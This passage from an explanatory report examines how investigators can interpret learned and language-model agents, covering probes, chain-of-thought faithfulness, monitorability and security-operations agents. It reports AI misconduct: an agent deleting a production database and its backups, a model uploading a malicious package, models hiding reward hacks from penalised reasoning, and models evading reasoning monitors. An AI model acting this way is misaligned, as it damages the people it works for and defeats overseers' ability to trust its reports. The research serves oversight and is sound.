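Like the tests of the agent's aim, the probe's training data would have to include backups that set off many alerts and intruders that set off few. Otherwise a probe for "intruder" might only be detecting alerts.

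### Where the methods stop working

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stored its plan as a list of its next ten actions in order. The probes for this list had 64 times as many parameters as the ones for single squares, yet did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. They concluded that the agent doesn't plan in that form. Someone who had tried only those probes might have concluded that it doesn't plan at all.

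A linear probe may also fail because the network stores the concept in a more complicated way. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value for each plan with a probe and took this as weak evidence that the agent doesn't compare plans. They later argued that the strength of the path activations works much like a Q-value.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look without naming the concepts first. Networks often spread each concept over many activations, so that, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, no single activation has a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations *h* as a list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for signs of coming success or failure in policies that control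 robots, uses this version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(z) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values, here 64 of 2,048. The *W*s and *b*s are learned. This training doesn't ensure that the features are relevant to the agent's choices. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a game-playing agent, therefore also trains the features to predict the agent's scores for its actions. People must still work out what each feature means, and only an intervention can show whether the agent uses it.

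Sokoban suits these methods unusually well. The board is a grid, and the DRC network stores information about each square in a matching place, so the researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a more ordinary network without memory, and early signs in a simplified Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The defence agent receives a table of readings, and its activations may have no such layout. If the company rents the agent from a supplier and has no access to its parameters, it cannot use any of these methods.

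### Large agents in 2026

Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent has 1.29 million parameters. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) probes Llama-2-7B, a language model with over 5,000 times as many, as it carries out household and science tasks in text-based worlds. Even Llama-2-7B is small and old by the standards of 2026. Other researchers are probing agents that do more practical work. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for a driving policy's plan for its own car and its predictions about the vehicles around it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) examines language-model agents just before they use a tool, to see whether their activations reveal missed or unnecessary tool use more clearly than logs do.

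According to *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers can read activations from the middle of a language model by converting them into words, the model's normal output. A robot's outputs are movements, which are harder to interpret.

Even in language models, the evidence for plans is patchy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed features that seemed to carry a plan for a coming word, and found that changing the same number of random active features did not have the same effect. It also probed for the animal that a model was going to name, and judged planning unlikely there. That result is hard to interpret because several features might carry the plan, and an intervention would have to change all of them. The interventions also excluded Qwen3-32B because the researchers' software didn't support it.

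The AI company Anthropic has used these methods on real incidents. In 2026, it assessed four cases in which its Claude language models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. Although Anthropic had the model's parameters and a full transcript, its analysis of the activations only "weakly suggested" that some of these statements might be inconsistent with the model's internal state or overstate its confidence.

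The clearer evidence came from a form of counterfactual replay, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when the model stopped.

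## Agents that write out their reasoning

The transcript that Anthropic's researchers edited contained written reasons, which the defence agent never produces. Many current agents are language models like Claude. They first learn to predict text, much of which people wrote, and later learn by reinforcement to complete tasks. Before acting, they often write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought.

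Suppose the company replaces its defence agent with one of these models. At 2:14, the new agent writes that a large night-time transfer from the database server looks like theft, then isolates the server. That sentence gives the reviewer the missing rationale only if the agent acted on the considerations in it, and the usual training doesn't reward the agent for doing so.

### What outcome training does to the text

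Let *x* be what the agent observes, *z* the reasoning it writes and *a* its action. The agent writes first and then acts in light of both the observation and the text, so the probability of the whole output is

$$\pi_\theta(z,a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x,z)$$

If the reward *R* depends only on the situation and the action, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,z)\big)\big]$$

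The same number multiplies the change to the text and the change to the action. Suppose the agent stops a real theft after writing that the data was going to a known criminal address, but it never looked up the address and responded only to the volume of data. The reward is 1, which makes both the false sentence and the isolation more likely.

The text still matters to training if it affects what the agent does. The average reward that follows a given text is

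$$U(z) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x,z)\,R(x,a)$$

If one line of reasoning leads to the right action 90% of the time and another 60%, training favours the first. If a true account and an invented one lead to the same actions, they have the same *U*, so training favours neither.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the agent's performance. They compared a driving model's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the reasoning matched what was on the road. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They call the link between the two inconclusive, and the comparison is too small to settle it.

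### Editing the reasoning

One test of faithfulness is to change the text and see whether the action changes to match. If a driving agent has written "keep to the lane" and researchers replace this with "turn right", a faithful agent should turn right. The reviewer could test the new defence agent by replacing "looks like theft" with "matches the nightly backup" and letting the agent continue. If the agent still isolates the server, that sentence did not determine its action.

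*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted the models' reasoning. It also cites work in which the final answer was present in a model's activations before the model wrote its first word.

The text can pass the test and still be incomplete. Suppose a high alert count leads the agent to write that the transfer looks like theft, and that sentence leads it to isolate the server. Editing the sentence would change the action, so the text would pass, even though it never mentions the alerts that started the process.

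The test can also give a false positive. Mendi and Bent studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, that decides at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent, much as the defence agent decides whether to isolate a server or wait. Speaking was the right choice in about 13% of the examples. The model can run with or without written reasoning.

| Version of the model | Spoke when it should have been silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken | Macro F1 score |
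|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% | 0.096 |
| Original, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% | 0.536 |
| Trained on decisions, without reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% | 0.620 |
| Trained on decisions, with reasoning | 62.4% | 23.7% | 0.367 |

Without reasoning, the original model speaks almost every time. If it switches from silence to speaking when researchers delete its reasoning, this may only show how it behaves without reasoning, whatever the deleted text said. Mendi and Bent therefore also replace the reasoning with neutral filler, which helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of having any text there.

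The table also shows a risk in switching reasoning on to investigate an incident. If the company's agent normally acts without reasoning, the version that explains its actions in the morning may follow a different policy from the one that ran overnight, and might not isolate the server at all.

### Planting a detail

The other common test adds something to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Since nothing else changed, the word caused the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

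An explanation can also be unfaithful by citing a detail that did not affect the decision. Cheah and colleagues therefore record whether each inserted detail changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose the reviewer tries this on the defence agent with 100 inserted details.

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the decision | 15 | 5 |
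| Detail did not change the decision | 8 | 72 |

The correlation between the two is

$$\phi = \frac{15 \times 72 - 8 \times 5}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 23 \times 77}} \approx 0.62$$

A perfectly faithful agent would score 1. Some older tests count only the cases where the detail mattered, and this agent would score 75% on them. An agent that listed every detail it saw would score 100% on those tests but zero on the correlation.

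The score covers only details that someone thought to plant. If nobody varies the alert count, an agent could score well without mentioning that it responds to alerts.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. The run was small and was not part of any released Google model.

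According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

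To see the incentive, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.5.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty better than an open shortcut, as its designers would want, but a silent shortcut is better than either.

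The 61% figure probably exaggerates the drop in disclosure. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means that it took 126 at the end. About 89 of the first group and 80 of the second would have been mentioned in its reasoning, a drop of only 10%. Even at the end, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were mentioned, so the model may have used fewer incriminating words each time while still disclosing most of them.

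However, reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut became much weaker evidence that the solution took none. Suppose one solution in five takes a shortcut, and the others never mention one. If a solution's reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the solution took one would be 2.7% at the start of the run and 8.3% by the end.

OpenAI too has reported accidentally grading written reasoning while training several of its models. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the text, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The effect of grading may therefore depend on how strong the training pressure is and how long it lasts. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

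### Why the text may become less informative

A model's written reasoning can become a worse guide to its behaviour even without any penalty on the text. Wang, Low and colleagues examined this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether the model will cause harm. They measured monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what it writes.

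A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning can omit any part of that reasoning without performing worse. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to work without written reasoning, as does initial training that makes it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

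The UK AI Security Institute's tests found similar results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A model that can control the text of its reasoning doesn't necessarily use it to deceive. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers found that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Newer models don't always have more control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

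### Training for faithful reasons

If outcome training doesn't reward truthful reasoning, an obvious response is to add a reward that does. Cheah and colleagues tried this with two language models of about 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a planted detail had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models still struggled to mention the details they had correctly identified.

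The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever influence and mention agreed:

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{mentioned} \Leftrightarrow \text{changed the decision}\}$$

With this reward, the correlation for the explanations reached 0.664 on the question types used in training and 0.691 on a set of questions from elsewhere. The training data has to contain enough details that matter, because an agent that never mentioned any of the 100 planted details above would still earn the reward 80 times.

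The training carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Cheah and colleagues planted either neutral words or hints about what the user believed. After training on neutral words, one of the two models became somewhat better at reporting the influence of the hints, but the other did not. Training on the hints did not make either model better at reporting the influence of neutral words. A company that trained its agent to report planted log entries could not assume that the agent would also report an influence nobody had planted.

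Foutter and colleagues trained a driving policy to keep its reasoning consistent with the camera images and with its planned path. The reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre. A second model, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the images and whether each later part fits the one before it. It also checks whether the planned path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification.

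They prove that reasoning which produces the action would pass all these checks, given a perfect checker. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent could write a consistent account while choosing its path in some other way. The new defence agent's sentence has this weakness. Its account of a large transfer, a suspicion of theft and an isolated server is consistent whether the agent was trying to stop a theft or to quieten alerts.

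Training with Pinocchio raised the faithfulness score by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training for accurate driving alone. Driving performance remained competitive. Foutter and colleagues also edited images to create rare situations, and the new policy responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing one. This test gives better evidence than the consistency score because it changes the scene and not just the wording. But the policy could respond to the scene without using its written reasoning.

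Mendi and Bent rewarded dependence on the text directly. Their reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{decision correct}\}\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where *d* is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 points if it depended on the completed reasoning and 1 point if it did not. The aim was to improve the reasoning version of the model, which made worse decisions than the version trained to decide without reasoning.

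The reward did not achieve this. The reasoning model scored 0.536 before training, 0.549 after training with the new reward and 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions alone. These differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. Mendi and Bent attribute this to the training method, which samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model wrongly stays silent in every attempt, every attempt scores zero, even with the bonus, because the bonus only multiplies the score. No attempt is then above average, so none is reinforced.

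The bonus might not have measured faithfulness anyway. A model could earn it by arguing for the wrong decision and reversing in the last sentence. Cutting off that sentence would change the decision, even if the argument had not influenced it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also requires that training not teach a model to write reasoning that looks open while hiding what matters. It acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this. Its method gives the model no direct feedback from a monitor, so that the model has no particular monitor to evade during training.

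### Asking for reasons afterwards

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and its backups at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its safety rules.

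The agent's apparent confession is weaker evidence about the cause than reasoning from before the deletion would be, because earlier reasoning could at least have influenced the action. The agent wrote its reply afterward, with the deletion and Crane's question in its context. When a language model rereads a transcript, it may recompute many of the activations it had at the time, but ordinary training does not reward it for reporting them correctly.

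Some parts of a reply like this are easy to check. The logs can show whether the agent looked anything up before deleting the database, and anyone can compare what it did with its instructions. The claim that it guessed is harder to confirm, because the agent might instead have had a general tendency to delete whatever blocked a task, with no particular belief about what the deletion would affect.

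An investigator could give the same transcript to a different language model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If that model also wrote that it had guessed and broken the rules, then writing the original reply would have required no knowledge of how the agent made the decision.

Questioning an agent after the event can still be useful. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that models' behaviour was easier to monitor when they were asked follow-up questions and a monitor was shown the reasoning they wrote before answering. When questioned, the new defence agent might disclose that it never looked for the backup schedule. The reviewer could then check this against the logs and use a replay to find out whether the schedule would have changed the agent's action.

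### The comparison with people

One objection is that this holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what influenced their own decisions. In one study, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everybody denied it.

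Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outside observer would. When they described some of their experiments to other people, those people guessed reasons similar to the ones participants had given. Such explanations can still be correct when the real cause is the obvious one. Language models may explain themselves in the same way, which would make their explanations least reliable when the cause is surprising and a reviewer most needs help.

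The objection is sound against anyone who dismisses written reasoning merely because it is sometimes wrong. People investigating a human operator's mistake would still interview the operator, but they would also compare the interview with the logs. It makes sense to check an agent's written reasoning against its logs in the same way. A reviewer can also run a copy of the agent a hundred times with one sentence of its reasoning changed, which is impossible with a human operator.

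The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980, in reply to Nisbett and Wilson, that people's reports are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves later. Their argument supports giving more weight to what an agent writes before acting than to what it writes afterward, though the mechanisms behind human and agent reports may have little in common.

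### When written reasoning is good evidence

An agent's written reasoning is most informative when the agent could not have done the task without it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Those findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it performs worse on hard tasks when it does so.

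By this standard, the sentence about theft at 2:14 is poor evidence. The original defence agent could isolate a server in response to a large transfer without writing anything, so a language model would hardly need to write out its reasons to do the same. If the agent had instead spent an hour tracing a login through six machines, using each result to decide where to look next, its notes would be better evidence because they would probably have guided the search. The reviewer could also compare them with the logs to see whether each step followed from the one before.

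An agent's disclosures are also better evidence than its omissions. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a leading reasoning model often wrote explicit plans to cheat on its task, and that a monitor that read this text detected cheating much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. If the defence agent had written that isolating the server would clear the alerts, the reviewer would have strong reason to suspect that clearing them was its aim. The reviewer could not rule out that aim if the agent had written only about theft.

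In either case, if the company kept the text in its logs, the reviewer could restart the agent from just before 2:14 and change what it had written. If the agent waits when the sentence describes a backup and isolates the server when it describes a theft, it probably acted at least partly on that sentence. The reviewer would also need a third version with neutral filler, because the agent may act differently whenever its own reasoning is missing, and would need to run each version many times, because the agent may choose differently by chance.

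## Learned agents in security operations and the rules that apply to them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Its software may decide which alerts deserve attention (triage), isolate machines, block user accounts or restore systems from clean copies. Many of these automated systems produce no written reasoning for a reviewer to edit.

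Mistakes in these tasks have different consequences. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert, an intruder can carry on unnoticed. If it wrongly isolates a server or blocks an account, staff can undo the action, but people lose access in the meantime. Restoring a server can erase whatever changed since the last clean copy, including evidence that a reviewer would need.

### What each kind of agent leaves behind

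| Kind of agent | What chooses the action | What a reviewer can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbook | Rules that a person wrote in advance | The rule that fired and the inputs that triggered it |
| Learned policy | A neural network trained by reward | The inputs and the action, plus probabilities or values if engineers logged them |
| Language-model agent | A language model that writes text and uses tools | Written reasoning, queries and their results, and the action |

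If a playbook had cut off the database server, the reviewer could have found the rule responsible. The rule might isolate any server that sends more than 50 gigabytes at night, and the reviewer could ask whoever wrote it why the limit was 50. The defence agent has no such rule and no author to ask. A language-model agent leaves the most material for the reviewer to examine, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones it acted on.

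Some systems combine these kinds. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system in which a learned policy works with language-model agents and a mechanism translates events into a narrative. If a language model describes an action that a separate policy chose, the description is a post-hoc explanation, even if it reads like the agent's own reasoning.

### Live networks and simulators

Security teams have used playbooks for years. The security company SentinelOne, which sells an alternative, calls them fixed decision trees that fail when events don't follow the script.

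Language-model agents are also in live use, at least for investigating alerts. In Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, SentinelOne reports that its Purple AI runs more than 8,500 critical investigations a day for its customers. It also reports more than 5,000 in one recent weekend, far fewer than two days at that rate would produce. Neither figure shows how many verdicts were correct or how many machines were isolated. SentinelOne has announced that Purple AI can also respond to attacks within limits set by each customer, but some workflow features were not yet generally available at the time.

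No public source appears to document a purely learned policy defending a production network. Many researchers train such policies in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that nobody uses CybORG-trained agents in operational settings. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) also describes learned security management as mostly limited to simulation.

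Researchers are testing agents in more realistic conditions. Hammar's platform trains them in a simulation based on measurements from a virtual copy of the target system, then tests them on that copy. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tried moving an agent from a simulator to a system with real hardware. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

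It is not yet clear that learned agents are better than hand-written rules. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a virtual network with automated attackers and simulated users. The learned agents did better overall and came closest to human operators. But in CAGE Challenge 4, carefully engineered rules beat the learned agents that competitors submitted. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) notes that the rules restored machines selectively, which the agents did not reliably learn to do.

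The invented defence agent is therefore ahead of documented practice, although a vendor could be running something similar without publishing it.

### Eleven pitfalls

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

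| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete definition of the task | 6% | 53% | 59% |
| A model of the task that does not fit the security problem | 26% | 9% | 35% |
| No remedy for the agent seeing only part of the situation | 30% | 30% | 61% |
| Missing training settings | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 58% | 9% | 67% |
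| No evidence that the policy had settled before training ended | 42% | 29% | 71% |
| No good case for using reinforcement learning | 12% | 32% | 44% |
| No separation of what the policy learned from advantages built into the task | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| An oversimplified environment | 18% | 23% | 41% |
| Assumptions that real deployments cannot meet | 15% | 14% | 29% |
| No allowance for attackers and networks that change | 35% | 20% | 55% |

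Counting only the clear cases lowers the average to about three pitfalls per paper. Several of the pitfalls are gaps in what a paper reports, so its agent may still be sound. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence. The others cover tasks such as detecting intrusions and disguising malware, so the percentages may differ for defence agents.

McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments to show the damage that some pitfalls can do. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2, where the best possible score is 0. Attackers and defenders in a real network don't take turns. Defenders that always moved before the attacker in training averaged −17.2 under the same conditions, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

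Changing the attacker had a similar effect. Defenders trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against it, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Training against both attackers improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. Against a mixture of the two, the score barely improved, from −61.4 to −60.2.

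Other experiments used attacking agents. One agent learned to find database vulnerabilities in examples that did not filter malicious input. It found 88.7% of the vulnerabilities in new examples of that kind, but only 29.8% in examples that did filter input. In a malware task, even random actions worked well, so much of the trained agents' success came from the actions available to them.

One demonstration is less convincing. An agent that looks for website flaws received the same input for several different attacks. Giving each attack its own input raised the share of flaws it found from 75.2% to 85.3%, but the results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

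### When the cause lies outside the policy

A reviewer can check whether a bad action came from the policy or from something outside it by asking whether an agent that had learned its task perfectly would have acted the same way. If training ended too early, a perfectly trained agent might have acted differently, in which case the fault is in the policy. If the agent sees only part of its environment, the reward is badly designed or the simulator is unrealistic, even a perfectly trained agent can cause an outage.

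Retraining can't fix partial observation. If the agent's input doesn't include the backup schedule, retraining can make it isolate servers less often, but it will then miss more thefts.

The reward can also determine which action the agent takes. If the designers had set the penalty for each minute offline at 2 points instead of 1, isolating the database server would have been worth about −66 and waiting about −45, so the agent would have waited. McFadden and colleagues give the extreme case of a defender that locks every account because its reward is misaligned. The same problem occurred in CyberBattleSim, where reward errors left an attacking agent stuck on machines it already controlled.

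An agent trained in an unrealistic simulator, such as one with far more thefts than the real network, learns responses that suit the simulator rather than the real network. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, warn that an agent trained without realistic users may learn to defend a network by disrupting normal traffic. They recommend including events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as scheduled backups.

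Methods that examine only the policy can easily miss these faults. SHAP, for example, could give the transfer volume a high score, but it can't score a backup schedule that the agent never received.

### How the reward changes the defender

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) studied how much a defender's behaviour depends on its reward. Most simulators use dense rewards, which penalise both compromised machines and defensive actions. Bates and colleagues compared these with sparse rewards, such as 1 point for each step in which the attacker controls no machine, and nothing otherwise. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting.

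Agents trained on different rewards need a common yardstick, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines. If *m* is the number of compromised machines, the score for step *t* is

$$\text{Score}(t) = \max\big(m_t^{\text{during}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\big)$$

The count during the step matters because the usual reward would miss a machine that an attacker takes over and the defender restores before the step ends.

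In MiniCAGE, a version of the sparse reward produced a very different defender than the standard reward did, with a slightly better average score (1.29 compared with 1.41, where lower is better).

| Average per 100-step episode | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of ordinary users' machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the critical server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
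| Times the attacker had privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Times the attacker disrupted the critical server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards partly because agents trained on them mostly confined the attacker to ordinary users' machines, which have the fewest privileges. However, the attacker disrupted the critical server about nine times as often against these agents as against agents trained on the standard reward, which deducts 10 points for that disruption. The standard-reward agents largely prevented this, so a company that cared most about that server could reasonably prefer them.

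Bates and colleagues also found that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. In MiniCAGE, agents with a sparse reward restored machines 66 times per episode, compared with 86 under the standard reward. This did not always hold in their other simulator, Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse reward restored a machine at all 100 steps, while agents that lost points for each restore did so 81 times.

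This kind of sparse reward would suit the defence agent badly because it does not penalise downtime. If the agent earned points only for keeping intruders out, isolating the database server would have a higher value than waiting whenever there was any chance of a theft.

Small changes to a reward can greatly change what an agent has an incentive to do. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make a defender more proactive. The original reward subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy, a fake machine meant to attract attackers. One new version added 20 points for placing a decoy and subtracted 5 for doing nothing. If an agent trained on that version filled a network with decoys, the settings file would be the first place to look for the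 cause.

### Learning in a realistic network

Agents often do worse outside the simulator they were trained in. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a success rate of only 66% when CybORG's developers moved policies to a matching network of virtual machines. Training in the real network would avoid the problem, but the agent's early mistakes would disrupt real work.

Du and Kiekintveld train their agent in what they call an operational network, a test network of eight machines with real software but scripted attackers and users. Every five seconds, the agent can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set a trap or wait. Three days of training on eight copies of the network allow at most about 4,100 episodes, so the agent also learns a model of the network and practises on futures that the model generates.

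Their example of an attack contains the same difficulty as the database incident. A backup job connects to a server while an intruder is also connected to it, and the two sessions overlap in the server's log. To help separate such events, the model keeps one set of numbers, *z*, for things the agent can influence and another, *u*, for what users do anyway. Only *z* depends directly on the agent's last action *a*:

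$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad p(u_t \mid u_{t-1})$$

A third set, τ, summarises the attacker's recent behaviour.

After training, FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. The better of two standard learning methods lost 102 and 76, and hand-written rules lost 138 and 88. When Du and Kiekintveld merged *u* into *z*, FOE-Dreamer's losses rose to 62 and 48. The comparison with the standard methods slightly favors FOE-Dreamer, because only its training used a record of the attacker's actions.

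A log of *u* and τ might help a reviewer find out whether the agent had information indicating a backup. A simple probe of *u* accounted for 72% to 79% of the variation in recent user activity, compared with 14% to 18% for *z*. But the policy acts on *z* and τ, not directly on *u*, so information in *u* may not affect its choice. The separation between *u* and *z* also failed briefly when user activity surged, and a backup could cause such a surge.

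While running the system, Du and Kiekintveld also noticed that the agent sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine before its estimate of the attacker had settled, which disrupted users for no benefit. When the two actions were otherwise equally good, the agent learned to isolate, apparently because isolation took less than a second and rebooting took two to six seconds. A reviewer who looked only for a security reason would miss this difference in speed. They have not tested the agent in a production network.

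### Duties to record and explain

Two European Union laws could require a company to record or explain what such an agent did. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. NIS2, a 2022 directive, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure.

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Recital 55, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In the European Commission's example, a system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic for attacks is not high-risk on this ground, but a system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*,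 the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports the same distinction.

The company's defence agent would therefore probably not be high-risk. It would be harder to classify if it could also shut down physical equipment. An agent that evaluated employees' behaviour and blocked their accounts might be high-risk under the Act's separate category for systems that monitor workers.

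If a security agent did qualify, Article 12 would require it to record events automatically, so that people could identify risks and monitor its operation. Its provider and the company using it would have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 comes closer to requiring an explanation, because users must be able to interpret the system's output. Neither article requires a record of the agent's reasons.

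These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report and investigate serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that staff reversed after 40 minutes would probably not qualify. Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure. They must consider whether the system caused the incident, but need not establish why the system acted as it did.

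Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employee might be able to use this right if a high-risk system led the company to block their account. The right does not cover critical-infrastructure systems. The articles on incidents and explanations have applied since 2 August 2026, but they depend on the definition of a high-risk system, which is one of the rules the EU postponed.

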